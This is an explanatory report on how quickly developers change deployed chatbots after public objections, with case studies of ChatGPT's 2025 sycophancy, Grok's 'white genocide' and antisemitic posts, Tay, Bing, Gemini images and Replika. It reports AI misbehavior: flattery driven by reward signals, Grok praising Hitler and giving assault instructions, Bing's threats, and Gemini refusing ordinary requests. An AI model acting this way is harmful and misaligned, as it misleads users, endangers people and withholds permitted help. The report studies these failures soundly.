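# How quickly public objections change the behavior of deployed AI models

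## What is being timed, and what a developer can change

A deployed AI model is a trained model that people outside the company that built it can use, through a chatbot, an app or another firm's software. Such models sometimes flatter their users, give dangerous advice, repeat prejudices or refuse harmless requests. When people object, the company that runs the model (its developer) may change it within hours, after a year, or never. The delay matters because one model answers many people, and any of them can receive the same bad answer until the developer changes the model.

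Published figures for the delay between a public objection and a change in a model's behavior are hard to compare, because companies, journalists and researchers measure it from different starting points to different end points. "Fixed" can also mean anything from adding one sentence to the model's instructions to putting it through a new round of training.

### Where a model's behavior comes from

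Most of a model's behavior comes from training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. Engineers begin with a base model, which has learned general patterns from a very large body of text. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers written by people or earlier models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the result. Training stores what the model has learned in its parameters, which are numbers that nobody can read as a list of rules.

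Besides training a model, a developer can give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that the developer can edit without retraining. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) examined 407 system prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed, from 62 vendors. They describe the system prompt as the main control available to product teams. By their rough automated count, about 58% of the words dealt with tools and procedures and about 5% with safety policy.

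Developers also use filters, separate software that checks a request or an answer and can block it. They add product features such as memory, selectable personalities or image editing, and they set rules on who may use the system. Changing any of these can alter what a user sees without changing the model. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, Anthropic traced a month of complaints about its coding tool to three changes outside the model's training: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt.

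A model's name therefore does not determine how it behaves. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged 75 through the API, the interface that other software uses to reach a model. On the public website, thirteen of fifteen runs under the same model name returned 0, and the other two returned 40 and 42. The researchers interpreted the zeros as a breakdown because the model gave no reasons for them.

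### The dated events and the intervals between them

The choice of dates matters a great deal, as an invented case shows. After an update, a company's health chatbot starts telling people that long-expired medicines are safe to take.

| Event | Meaning | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The disputed behavior first reaches users | 1 February: the update goes out |
| First objection | The earliest datable public complaint, report or test result about the behavior | 1 March: a pharmacist posts screenshots |
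| Acknowledgement | The developer first concedes in public that there is a problem | 14 March: the company apologizes, a day after a newspaper story |
| First change | The developer's first technical or access change aimed at the behavior, however partial | 15 March: the company adds a line to the system prompt |
| Verified change | Someone outside the company first tests the system and finds the behavior gone or much reduced | 1 November: a university team finds the advice gone |
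| Recurrence | The same or a closely similar behavior returns after a change | The next January: a new model gives the advice again |

The company can truthfully say that it acted in two days, counting from the newspaper story to when it added a line to the prompt. That edit came two weeks after the pharmacist's post. The university team counts eight months, ending with the release of a retrained model in October, because the added line worked only on the plainest wording of the question.

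This report distinguishes three intervals. *Detection lag* is the time from the start of the behavior to the first objection, here four weeks. *Response latency* is the time from the first objection to the first change, here two weeks. *Repair latency* is the time from the first objection to a verified change, here eight months. The two days in the company's statement match none of these, because the company counted from a news story that appeared twelve days after the first complaint.

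Repair latency depends partly on when somebody tests the model. If the retrained model was released on 10 October, three weeks of the eight months came from the delay in testing rather than from the company. For some objections, no change is seen during the observation period, and the latency of these "censored" cases is known only to exceed the time observed. No interval measures harm directly. A heavily used system can do more damage in two days than a little-used one in eight months, so exposure, meaning the amount of disputed output or the number of people reached before the change, needs its own count.

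A *public objection* is a complaint, report, test result or legal filing about what a deployed system does, made by someone outside the developer where others can find it. It need not be correct or come from a majority of users. Private complaints matter too, but outsiders can rarely tell when they were made. If a developer had warning well before the first objection on record, the measured response time will be shorter than the real one.

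A *change* means that the deployed system now produces something different, or that different people can access it. An apology or a promise does not count. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) sorts reported responses to thousands of AI incidents into categories that include announced commitments, without checking that anyone carried them out. That suits a study of what organizations say after a failure, but here it would make changes look faster than they are.

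A chatbot's admission of error does not count as a change in its deployed behavior. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) reports that when researchers criticized the answers of six models, the models acknowledged the harm within the same conversation in every eligible case. A separate conversation starts without that correction, so the next user gets the original behavior.

A model's behavior can also change without an announcement. In late October 2025, the Grok website gave Scarso and colleagues scores ranging from 10 to 92 for the ethnonationalist claim. Two weeks later, its scores stayed between 70 and 75, while the API average remained at 24.8. xAI documented no change, and the only clue to the cause was a post Musk had shared, which cited unnamed company sources on an update to the system prompt.

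Published prompts are of limited help in dating such edits. Of the five leading products in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), only Grok and Anthropic's Claude had public default prompts, and the prompt in use still varied with the app and the tools switched on. Patsakis and colleagues compared official and leaked prompts for five Claude models and found that the official ones averaged about 3,100 words and the leaked ones about 20,200. Verifying a change therefore requires a dated outside test of the version that ordinary people use.

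### The possible changes, from fastest to slowest

Editing the system prompt is usually the quickest step, and a developer can do it in an evening. OpenAI did this first, late on a Sunday night, to counter the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. A prompt edit can change tone, length, stated opinions and how the model handles a named topic. It does not change the model's abilities or learned tendencies, and it affects only the products that use that prompt. It can also make the model perform worse in other ways. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to its coding tool's prompt asking for final responses of at most 100 words unless the task needed more. The line had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure, and the company removed it on 20 April.

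Blocking particular words or requests needs no retraining either, though someone has to write and test the filter. Filters work well on outputs with a recognizable form, such as malware or the genetic sequence of a virus. They work less well on anything people can rephrase, and a broad filter also blocks harmless requests. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) leaves such filters out of its list of 48 ways to modify a trained model because they constrain outputs without changing the model.

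Switching off a feature works well when the problem is confined to that feature, but everyone who used it harmlessly loses it too. The most extreme version is withdrawing the whole system, which happened quickly in two early cases. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) reports that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. Little other software depended on either system yet. O'Brien, Ee and Williams worry that companies will hesitate longer once many other products rely on a model, which seems right because a shutdown would break those products too.

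A rollback replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one. OpenAI took around 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o, mostly because it had to keep the service stable. Users return to behavior the developer already knows, but lose whatever the update had improved. A rollback doesn't fix a fault that the earlier version also had.

Retraining is slower than changing a prompt or filter, but it can shift tendencies that neither can reach. Because it updates the whole model, it also risks disrupting abilities that nobody complained about. GPT-4o received five major updates in roughly its first year, each with new fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which gives some idea of the usual pace. Building a new base model takes months.

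Age and access rules differ from the other changes a developer can make. They protect the people they exclude but change nothing for the remaining users. A developer can block a single account in minutes. To apply a rule to a whole class of people, such as everyone under 18, the developer has to find out who its users are, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is hardest for people who reach the model through another company's app. For that reason, developers usually introduce such rules last.

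All of these options depend on the developer still controlling access to the model. Once anyone can download its parameters, a new prompt, filter or rollback affects only those who choose to adopt it. The speeds above also exclude the time needed to diagnose a problem. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of its memory bug, partly because two unrelated experiments made the fault hard to reproduce.

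### Suppressing an output and removing its cause

A prompt line or a filter can hide a behavior whose source remains in the model. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish *removal*, which takes away the influence of particular training data, from *suppression*, which keeps certain content out of the model's outputs. They argue that suppression is always imperfect because no filter can anticipate every request and use. Removal is also limited, because models generalize from everything else they have learned. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and train a new model from scratch, at great cost, and the new model might still draw something very like Spiderman.

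OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. A check of its verbal habits showed that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before. The habit grew with later models, and engineers eventually traced much of it to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. During training, the reward signal for that personality had tended to score answers with goblins or gremlins higher than answers without them. The habit then spread to conversations that did not use the personality.

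OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, dropped the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes addressed the cause, but they came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already started. Mentions of goblins increased again in the new model, so OpenAI suppressed them in Codex, its coding tool, by adding an instruction to the prompt. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creatures back.

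The episode is hard to time because the result depends on the starting point. Four months passed between the first complaints and the retirement of the personality, but those complaints were about tone, and nobody outside had yet objected to goblins in particular. Counting from the later surge under GPT-5.4 gives a much shorter figure. The evidence that mentions fell comes from OpenAI's own usage data, so the account supplies a first change and a recurrence but no independently verified change. Suppressing a behavior tends to produce this pattern, in which response latency is short but the behavior returns with the next model.

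### How objections reach a developer

Users can object most directly inside the product, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and report buttons. Developers see this feedback first, and outsiders see almost none of it. Developers also use the ratings in training, with mixed results, because people tend to approve of answers that match their own views.

Social media posts are public and carry dates, but they are noisy. When Anthropic began looking into complaints about its coding tool in early March 2026, it could not at first tell them from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic says that reports through the tool's feedback command and public posts with specific examples that engineers could reproduce eventually helped. Press coverage often comes well after the first objection, but it combines scattered complaints into one story that a company's management has to answer.

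Researchers can supply systematic tests, but *FLARE-AI* (2026) reports that even experienced AI researchers struggle to locate reporting channels, which range from structured forms to open-ended email inboxes. A person who finds a flaw affecting several companies has to notify each one separately.

Business customers can complain through contracts and account managers, and can switch to another provider. They do not always want a quick correction, since a customer whose own product depends on the model may object more to a sudden restriction than to the original fault. Courts, regulators and governments are usually slower to act, but they can impose penalties, order a company to change its system or bar it from a market. Their cases also produce dated filings and orders, which makes them some of the easiest to time.

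## Companies' own accounts of changes made within hours or days

Many of the fastest changes on record are known through post-mortems, in which companies describe what went wrong and what they did about it. A post-mortem can give the hour of an internal edit, which no outsider could observe, but the company that writes it has the most to gain from looking quick. For ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 and Grok's antisemitic posts that July, outsiders can check parts of the company's account against users' posts, system prompts and interviews with employees.

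### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Users complained right away that the chatbot praised whatever they wrote. When one asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). By Saturday the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering, and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

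OpenAI monitored usage data and feedback over the weekend. It edited the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and started the rollback on Monday. Free users got the earlier version back overnight, and paying users were due to get it later on Tuesday.

OpenAI edited the prompt a little over three days after the first users received the update, and a little over two days after everyone had it. It finished the rollback about five days after the rollout began. The company therefore took at most two days to notice the problem and roughly two days to respond to it. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week but did not estimate how many conversations the update had affected.

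The fault came from training. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The ratings were useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But in an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that its changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, while the ratings favored agreeable answers. It thought that other parts of the update, including changes to ChatGPT's memory, might also have contributed.

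Testing before release did not stop the update. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their ratings and habits with those of everyone else. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the version staff called HH did best, with users preferring its answers and being more likely to return to it daily. Thumbs-up ratings had helped train the model and also counted in its favor in the test, so the test was badly suited to catching an overly flattering model. OpenAI's release checks did not include a flattery test, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

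That left the judgment of employees who had spent time talking to the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users in the trial liked it. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, the researchers' word for flattery and excessive agreement, during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, people at OpenAI had identified the problem before any user of the finished update could object.

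Thumbs-up ratings helped to cause the sycophancy that users' screenshots exposed. This may be because different people were judging it. Someone who clicks thumbs-up is rating praise of their own idea, often after a single answer, while the screenshots showed that praise to strangers with no stake in the idea. In a Reddit post that Willison (2025) reproduces, ChatGPT described a plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius, and the user reported that it had recommended investing $30,000. OpenAI conceded in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

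OpenAI made the Sunday edit to the system prompt before it had settled on an explanation for the problem. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, announced that the model had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and that the company had found a fix. Willison, a programmer who follows such changes, then compared the old and new prompts, which a user had extracted from ChatGPT. OpenAI had removed an instruction to "match the user's vibe" and added one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The company later confirmed that the old instruction had not caused the problem and that the new one was a temporary measure until the rollback.

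The rollback did not remove all of the flattery, which users had complained about before the April update. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) reproduces an 18 April post in which a user, Craig Weiss, called ChatGPT "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met". Weiss was probably using the late March version, the one OpenAI later restored. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept that version because the model would have lost gains in math, science and coding if the company had gone back further.

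Counting from Weiss's post, the first change took nine days instead of two. OpenAI released GPT-5, a less validating default model, on 7 August, nearly four months after the post, and soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users who missed it. In October, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health issues. This is outside evidence of improvement on a related problem, but the comparison did not directly measure flattery.

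### Grok's replies about South Africa in May 2025

Users of the social network X can tag @grok in a post, and Grok answers in a reply that anyone can read. This makes strange behavior easy to spot and date, at least until someone deletes the replies.

In February 2025, users found that xAI had instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who he said had come from OpenAI and not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He said xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's answers to the same questions remained softer than before, even after the instruction was removed. In tests that April, Grok no longer named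 the two men as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects other controls, such as fine-tuning. New search results could also have altered the answers, and nobody outside xAI can tell which explanation is correct.

On Wednesday 14 May, Grok answered questions about baseball salaries, cartoons and a photograph of a dog with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, was the first to document the replies, that same day. They stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and many were deleted. xAI said someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company restored the previous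 version of the prompt.

The detection lag and the response latency were thus both under a day. Their length in hours is unknown because xAI published the time of the modification but not the time of its removal. xAI took longer to explain the modification than to remove it, ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day before posting its statement late on Thursday.

Critics doubted the explanation mainly because xAI did not identify the person responsible. Musk, who was born in South Africa, often shares claims that white people there suffer disproportionate violence, and this was the second time in three months that the company had attributed a politically convenient prompt change to someone acting without approval. None of this proves that Musk or another executive ordered the edit, but xAI's account shows that someone could change a public chatbot's instructions without review.

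The day after the South African replies, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. xAI did not make clear whether the same modification caused this. On 21 May, a week after the first objection, a small outside check by The Decoder found Grok answering questions on both subjects from mainstream academic sources.

xAI made three promises: to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. All three bear on the next failure, less than eight weeks later.

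### Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

Musk had complained in June that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it. On 4 July he announced that Grok had improved significantly. By 8 July, Grok was praising Adolf Hitler, repeating antisemitic stereotypes and calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. It also gave users instructions for breaking into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota attorney, and assaulting him. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) quotes Stancil describing "hundreds and hundreds" of such posts.

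xAI (2025) later published an unusually exact chronology. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, an update to code that runs before a question reaches the model began adding old, discarded instructions to Grok's prompt. Staff noticed bad responses on Tuesday morning and started to investigate. At about 3:13 p.m. they disabled Grok's replies on X. The gap is 16 hours and 13 minutes, in line with the company's figure of 16 hours. From the discovery to the shutdown took at least three hours, since the staff noticed the problem before noon.

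To find the cause, engineers removed individual instructions and tested what changed. They blamed a line telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and lines telling it to match the tone of a post and to reply like a human. xAI said these made Grok copy the attitudes of the posts it was answering, so its replies tended to be hateful when earlier posts in a conversation were. The company deleted the added instructions and said the underlying model had played no part. It published its apology late on Friday 11 July.

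The historian Angus Johnston called this explanation "easily falsified". He pointed out in TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) that Grok started one of the most widely shared antisemitic exchanges. Nobody had posted anything bigoted earlier in the conversation, and several users argued with Grok to no avail. Copying does not explain that exchange, though it could still account for many other posts.

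xAI's dates do not cover everything either. On Sunday 6 July, more than a day before the faulty update, Ha (2025), in *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’*, was already reporting on an offensive reply. A user had asked whether a particular group running Hollywood injected "subversive themes" into films. Grok's answer began with "Yes, Jewish executives", according to The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*. The question was a leading one and the answer far milder than those of Tuesday, so the later update may well have made things worse. Still, the first dated objection to antisemitic output from the improved Grok came about two days before the shutdown, not 16 hours.

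xAI's list of causes also omits a deliberate edit. On 6 July the company published a new prompt telling Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that it could substantiate them. Saeedy reports that, according to GitHub's logs, xAI removed this instruction on the night of 8 July. The removal may have been a precaution, but it suggests that someone at the company thought the instruction might have contributed to the problem.

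The instruction encouraging politically incorrect claims was back in Grok's prompt within about a week. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that the revised version asked for "empirical evidence" to back such claims. By 15 July xAI was also dealing with problems in Grok 4, which it had released the day after the shutdown. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found the viral posts about the earlier failure and answered "MechaHitler". It also looked up Musk's opinions when asked for its own. xAI responded to both problems by adding lines to the prompt, including an instruction to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. Willison recorded the additions.

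In its statement, xAI cited "increased abusive usage" as its reason for acting. Pressure also came from outside X. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, condemned the update on Tuesday, and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Turkey blocked some access to Grok and that Poland planned a complaint to the European Commission. News of the Turkish and Polish actions appeared around the time of the shutdown or later, so public anger on X is the more likely trigger.

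### Tay, Bing and Gemini

Microsoft had faced a similar problem nine years earlier with Tay, an experimental chatbot with the manner of a teenager, which it launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users soon provoked it into posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it down within a day. Two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologized in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and said that Tay would come back only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent. The following week, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing and soon withdrew it again.

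Microsoft chose a milder remedy for its Bing search chatbot, which runs on OpenAI's technology and opened to a limited number of users on 7 February 2023. In long conversations, the chatbot made threatening remarks, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. Microsoft explained that very long sessions could confuse the model. It added that most people found their answer within five exchanges and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

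The limit ended conversations before they reached the length at which the chatbot usually began to misbehave, without changing the model itself. It also cut off harmless conversations. After a backlash from users, Microsoft began to relax the limit within days, first to six exchanges per conversation and 60 per day. It raised the daily limit to 100 on 24 February. On 8 March, Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi announced limits of ten per conversation and 120 per day, citing "steady progress with quality of experience", according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023). His announcement included no figure for how often the chatbot still misbehaved.

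Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot, then called Bard, at the start of February 2024. Around 20 February, X users began sharing generated images that showed historical figures, including Nazi-era German soldiers, in an implausible range of ethnicities. Google acknowledged on 21 February that some historical images were inaccurate, and the next day it stopped generating images of people until further notice. In a company post on 23 February, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained that engineers had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had not accounted for requests where that made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some ordinary requests.

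Google therefore responded about two days after the complaints became widespread and three weeks after the launch. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on 26 February that he hoped to have the feature working again within a few weeks. It returned on 28 August, after 188 days, with a new image model called Imagen 3, and at first only for paying subscribers using English.

### How the changes compare

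| Case | Onset, by the company's account | First change | Interval | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | 23 March 2016 | Microsoft withdrew the chatbot | Under a day | Accidental return, then a second withdrawal |
| Bing | 7 February 2023 | Microsoft limited the length of conversations | 10 days | Looser limits within days |
| Gemini images | Start of February 2024 | Google switched off images of people | 3 weeks | New image model after six months |
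| GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | OpenAI edited the system prompt | 3 days | Rollback in two days, new default model in August |
| Grok, May | 14 May 2025 | xAI restored the earlier prompt | Hours | Holocaust answer the next day |
| Grok, July | 7 July 2025 | xAI switched off replies on X | 16 hours | Disputed prompt line back within about a week |

The intervals in the table run from onset, as the companies' own figures usually do, so each one includes the detection lag.

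Each company first switched something off, edited an instruction or restored an earlier version, rather than retraining a model. Their options depended on when the fault had entered the system. Grok in May and GPT-4o in April had gone wrong after a recent change, so xAI and OpenAI could restore an earlier version. Tay, Bing and Gemini's image feature were new products with no better version to return to, so Microsoft and Google could only withdraw or restrict them while they worked on the cause.

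The tools that allow fast changes can also cause failures. Grok had three failures in six months that began with a wrong or discarded instruction. OpenAI's error was in training, and its first statement announced that the rollback was complete and listed better training methods among the work still to be done. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reported at the time that experts saw no easy fix for overly agreeable models.

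OpenAI and Google eventually replaced the faulty models with new ones, but it is hard to say how much the complaints contributed, because both companies release new models regularly and each release changes many behaviors at once. OpenAI clearly edited a prompt on a Sunday night because of the objections, but they explain much less about when it released GPT-5.

### Gaps in the companies' accounts

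Companies choose which failures to explain, and they have the most reason to explain those the public has already seen. All six cases in the table produced public ridicule or outrage. OpenAI was slower to respond to a problem that appeared mostly in private conversations. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders began receiving emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

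Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. Neither of OpenAI's statements about the April update mentions the March emails. The emails were private, so they do not count as a first objection here, but OpenAI released a less validating default model about five months after them. Someone who read only the post-mortem would conclude that OpenAI took three days to act.

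The accounts also contain few measurements. OpenAI had no release test for flattery in April, so it could not compare scores from before the update and after the rollback. xAI said it had simulated the posts and conversations that triggered Grok's behavior and confirmed that the problem was gone, but its statement includes no results. OpenAI did publish such figures for goblins, as did Anthropic for its coding tool.

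The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the best before-and-after comparison for Grok. New York Times reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API, and repeated them with the system prompts xAI had used on different dates. Most of those prompts were available because of the company's promise in May. By 11 July, the edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. The answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, which suggests the prompts caused the shift.

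This was a reconstruction, not a test of the public chatbot, and Scarso and colleagues later found that Grok's API and website could give very different answers. The questions were also about political opinions. The results cannot show when, or how completely, the antisemitic replies stopped, so it is still unknown how long the July fix took.

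## When users object to the correction itself

In April 2025, users complained that ChatGPT flattered them. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a model that flattered less, and thousands of users campaigned to get GPT-4o back. Two years earlier, the company behind Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner, had also changed its product, met a second wave of objections from people who had liked it as it was, and partly gave way, as OpenAI later did.

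### GPT-4o's removal and return

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT the same day. Willison noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) that accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5, and existing conversations switched to the new model automatically. Only API customers kept access to the older models.

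Complaints filled ChatGPT's main forum on Reddit almost at once. Some users had lost a model their work depended on, while others felt the loss personally. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life".

Just before noon Pacific time on Friday, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to Plus, its $20-a-month plan, and would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. (Platformer dates the promise to Sunday, but Willison copied it on Friday, six minutes after Altman posted it.) The model reappeared over the weekend behind a setting called "show legacy models", according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. On Tuesday 12 August, OpenAI returned it to the main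 menu for all paying users, but did not restore it for free users. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

OpenAI made the promise after about a day and the first change after two or three days. It could move that fast because it was still running GPT-4o for API customers and only had to reopen access.

Reopening access did not restore everything users had liked. In October, Futurism reported complaints that companions running on ChatGPT still behaved differently and that GPT-4o would no longer engage in sexual talk. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 3 October partly explain this. They announced that ChatGPT would pass sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected a model that does not reason before answering, such as GPT-4o. A user in acute distress who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore receive an answer from its replacement.

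Not all users agreed with the protesters. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* notes that a large proportion of users praised GPT-5 as more professional and capable. The protesters also wanted different things. A Syracuse University researcher analyzed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign and found emotional attachment in about 27% of them, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. The researcher concluded that attachment alone did not drive the protest, and that the main cause was that users were forced to switch. Because the posts came from a protest hashtag, they can't show how many other users agreed.

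### The retirement that protest did not reverse

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Altman had promised "plenty of notice", but users got 15 days. Platformer had argued in August for at least several months. Later in 2026, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice before retiring o3.

OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers preferred its warmth and needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model. It said their feedback had since shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. Most usage had shifted to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

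That 0.1% could represent about 700,000 people, based on ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users in August 2025, although OpenAI did not say what total it had used. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only to paying customers, so the share among people who could choose it must have been higher.

Users attached to the model were still gathering on Reddit and Discord, but this time OpenAI removed it on schedule. Release notes up to August 2026 don't show the model returning to ChatGPT, so this is a censored case with a latency of more than six months. OpenAI had less to lose by refusing than in August 2025, when it took away most users' default model overnight. By January, most of them had already moved on.

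### Replika's reversal in 2023

In Replika's case, the first objection came from a regulator. Luka, the American company behind the app, charged $19.99 a month for a subscription that included erotic role-play. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their chatbot.

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority issued an urgent order that barred Luka from processing the personal data of users in Italy. Press reports had described risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people, and the authority found that Replika had no age verification, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue.

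Although the order applied to Italy, Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide, including for adult subscribers, without telling them beforehand. Chatbots that had returned users' advances now replied "let's change the subject". Users described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

Late on Friday 24 March, Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, announced that the company was restoring the feature for some users, as Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023) reported. Only users who had signed up before 1 February could go back to the earlier version.

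The interval depends on when the feature disappeared. De Freitas and colleagues use 3 February, the day news of the order broke, which gives seven weeks. IBTimes UK puts the change in about the second week of February, which gives about six. Luka may also have adjusted its filters more than once. Even six weeks is far longer than the weekend OpenAI needed, but Luka had to satisfy a regulator as well as its customers.

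The Italian case outlasted both changes, and in 2025 the Italian Data Protection Authority fined Luka €5 million after concluding that the infringements it alleged in February 2023 had occurred. By then, an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, had also listed the removal of the sexual features as an incident because of the emotional harm to users. Luka had removed the features in response to the regulator, which was trying to protect a different group.

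### What researchers measured

De Freitas, of Harvard Business School, and colleagues used the Replika episode to study how attached users were and how they reacted to the change. They first surveyed 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit, who rated their relationship with the chatbot as closer, more supportive and more satisfying than their relationship with a close friend. Only relationships with close family members scored higher.

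In a second survey, 120 users imagined losing various things forever and rated how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. Replika averaged 64, a pet 75 and a favorite brand 47. Users also rated how disappointed they would be, to check that they were not just reporting annoyance at losing a product. They expected to mourn Replika more than a favorite app or car, but their expected disappointment did not differ significantly.

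The third study used software to classify the emotion in each of 12,793 posts written on Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023.

| Measure | Before 3 February | After 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
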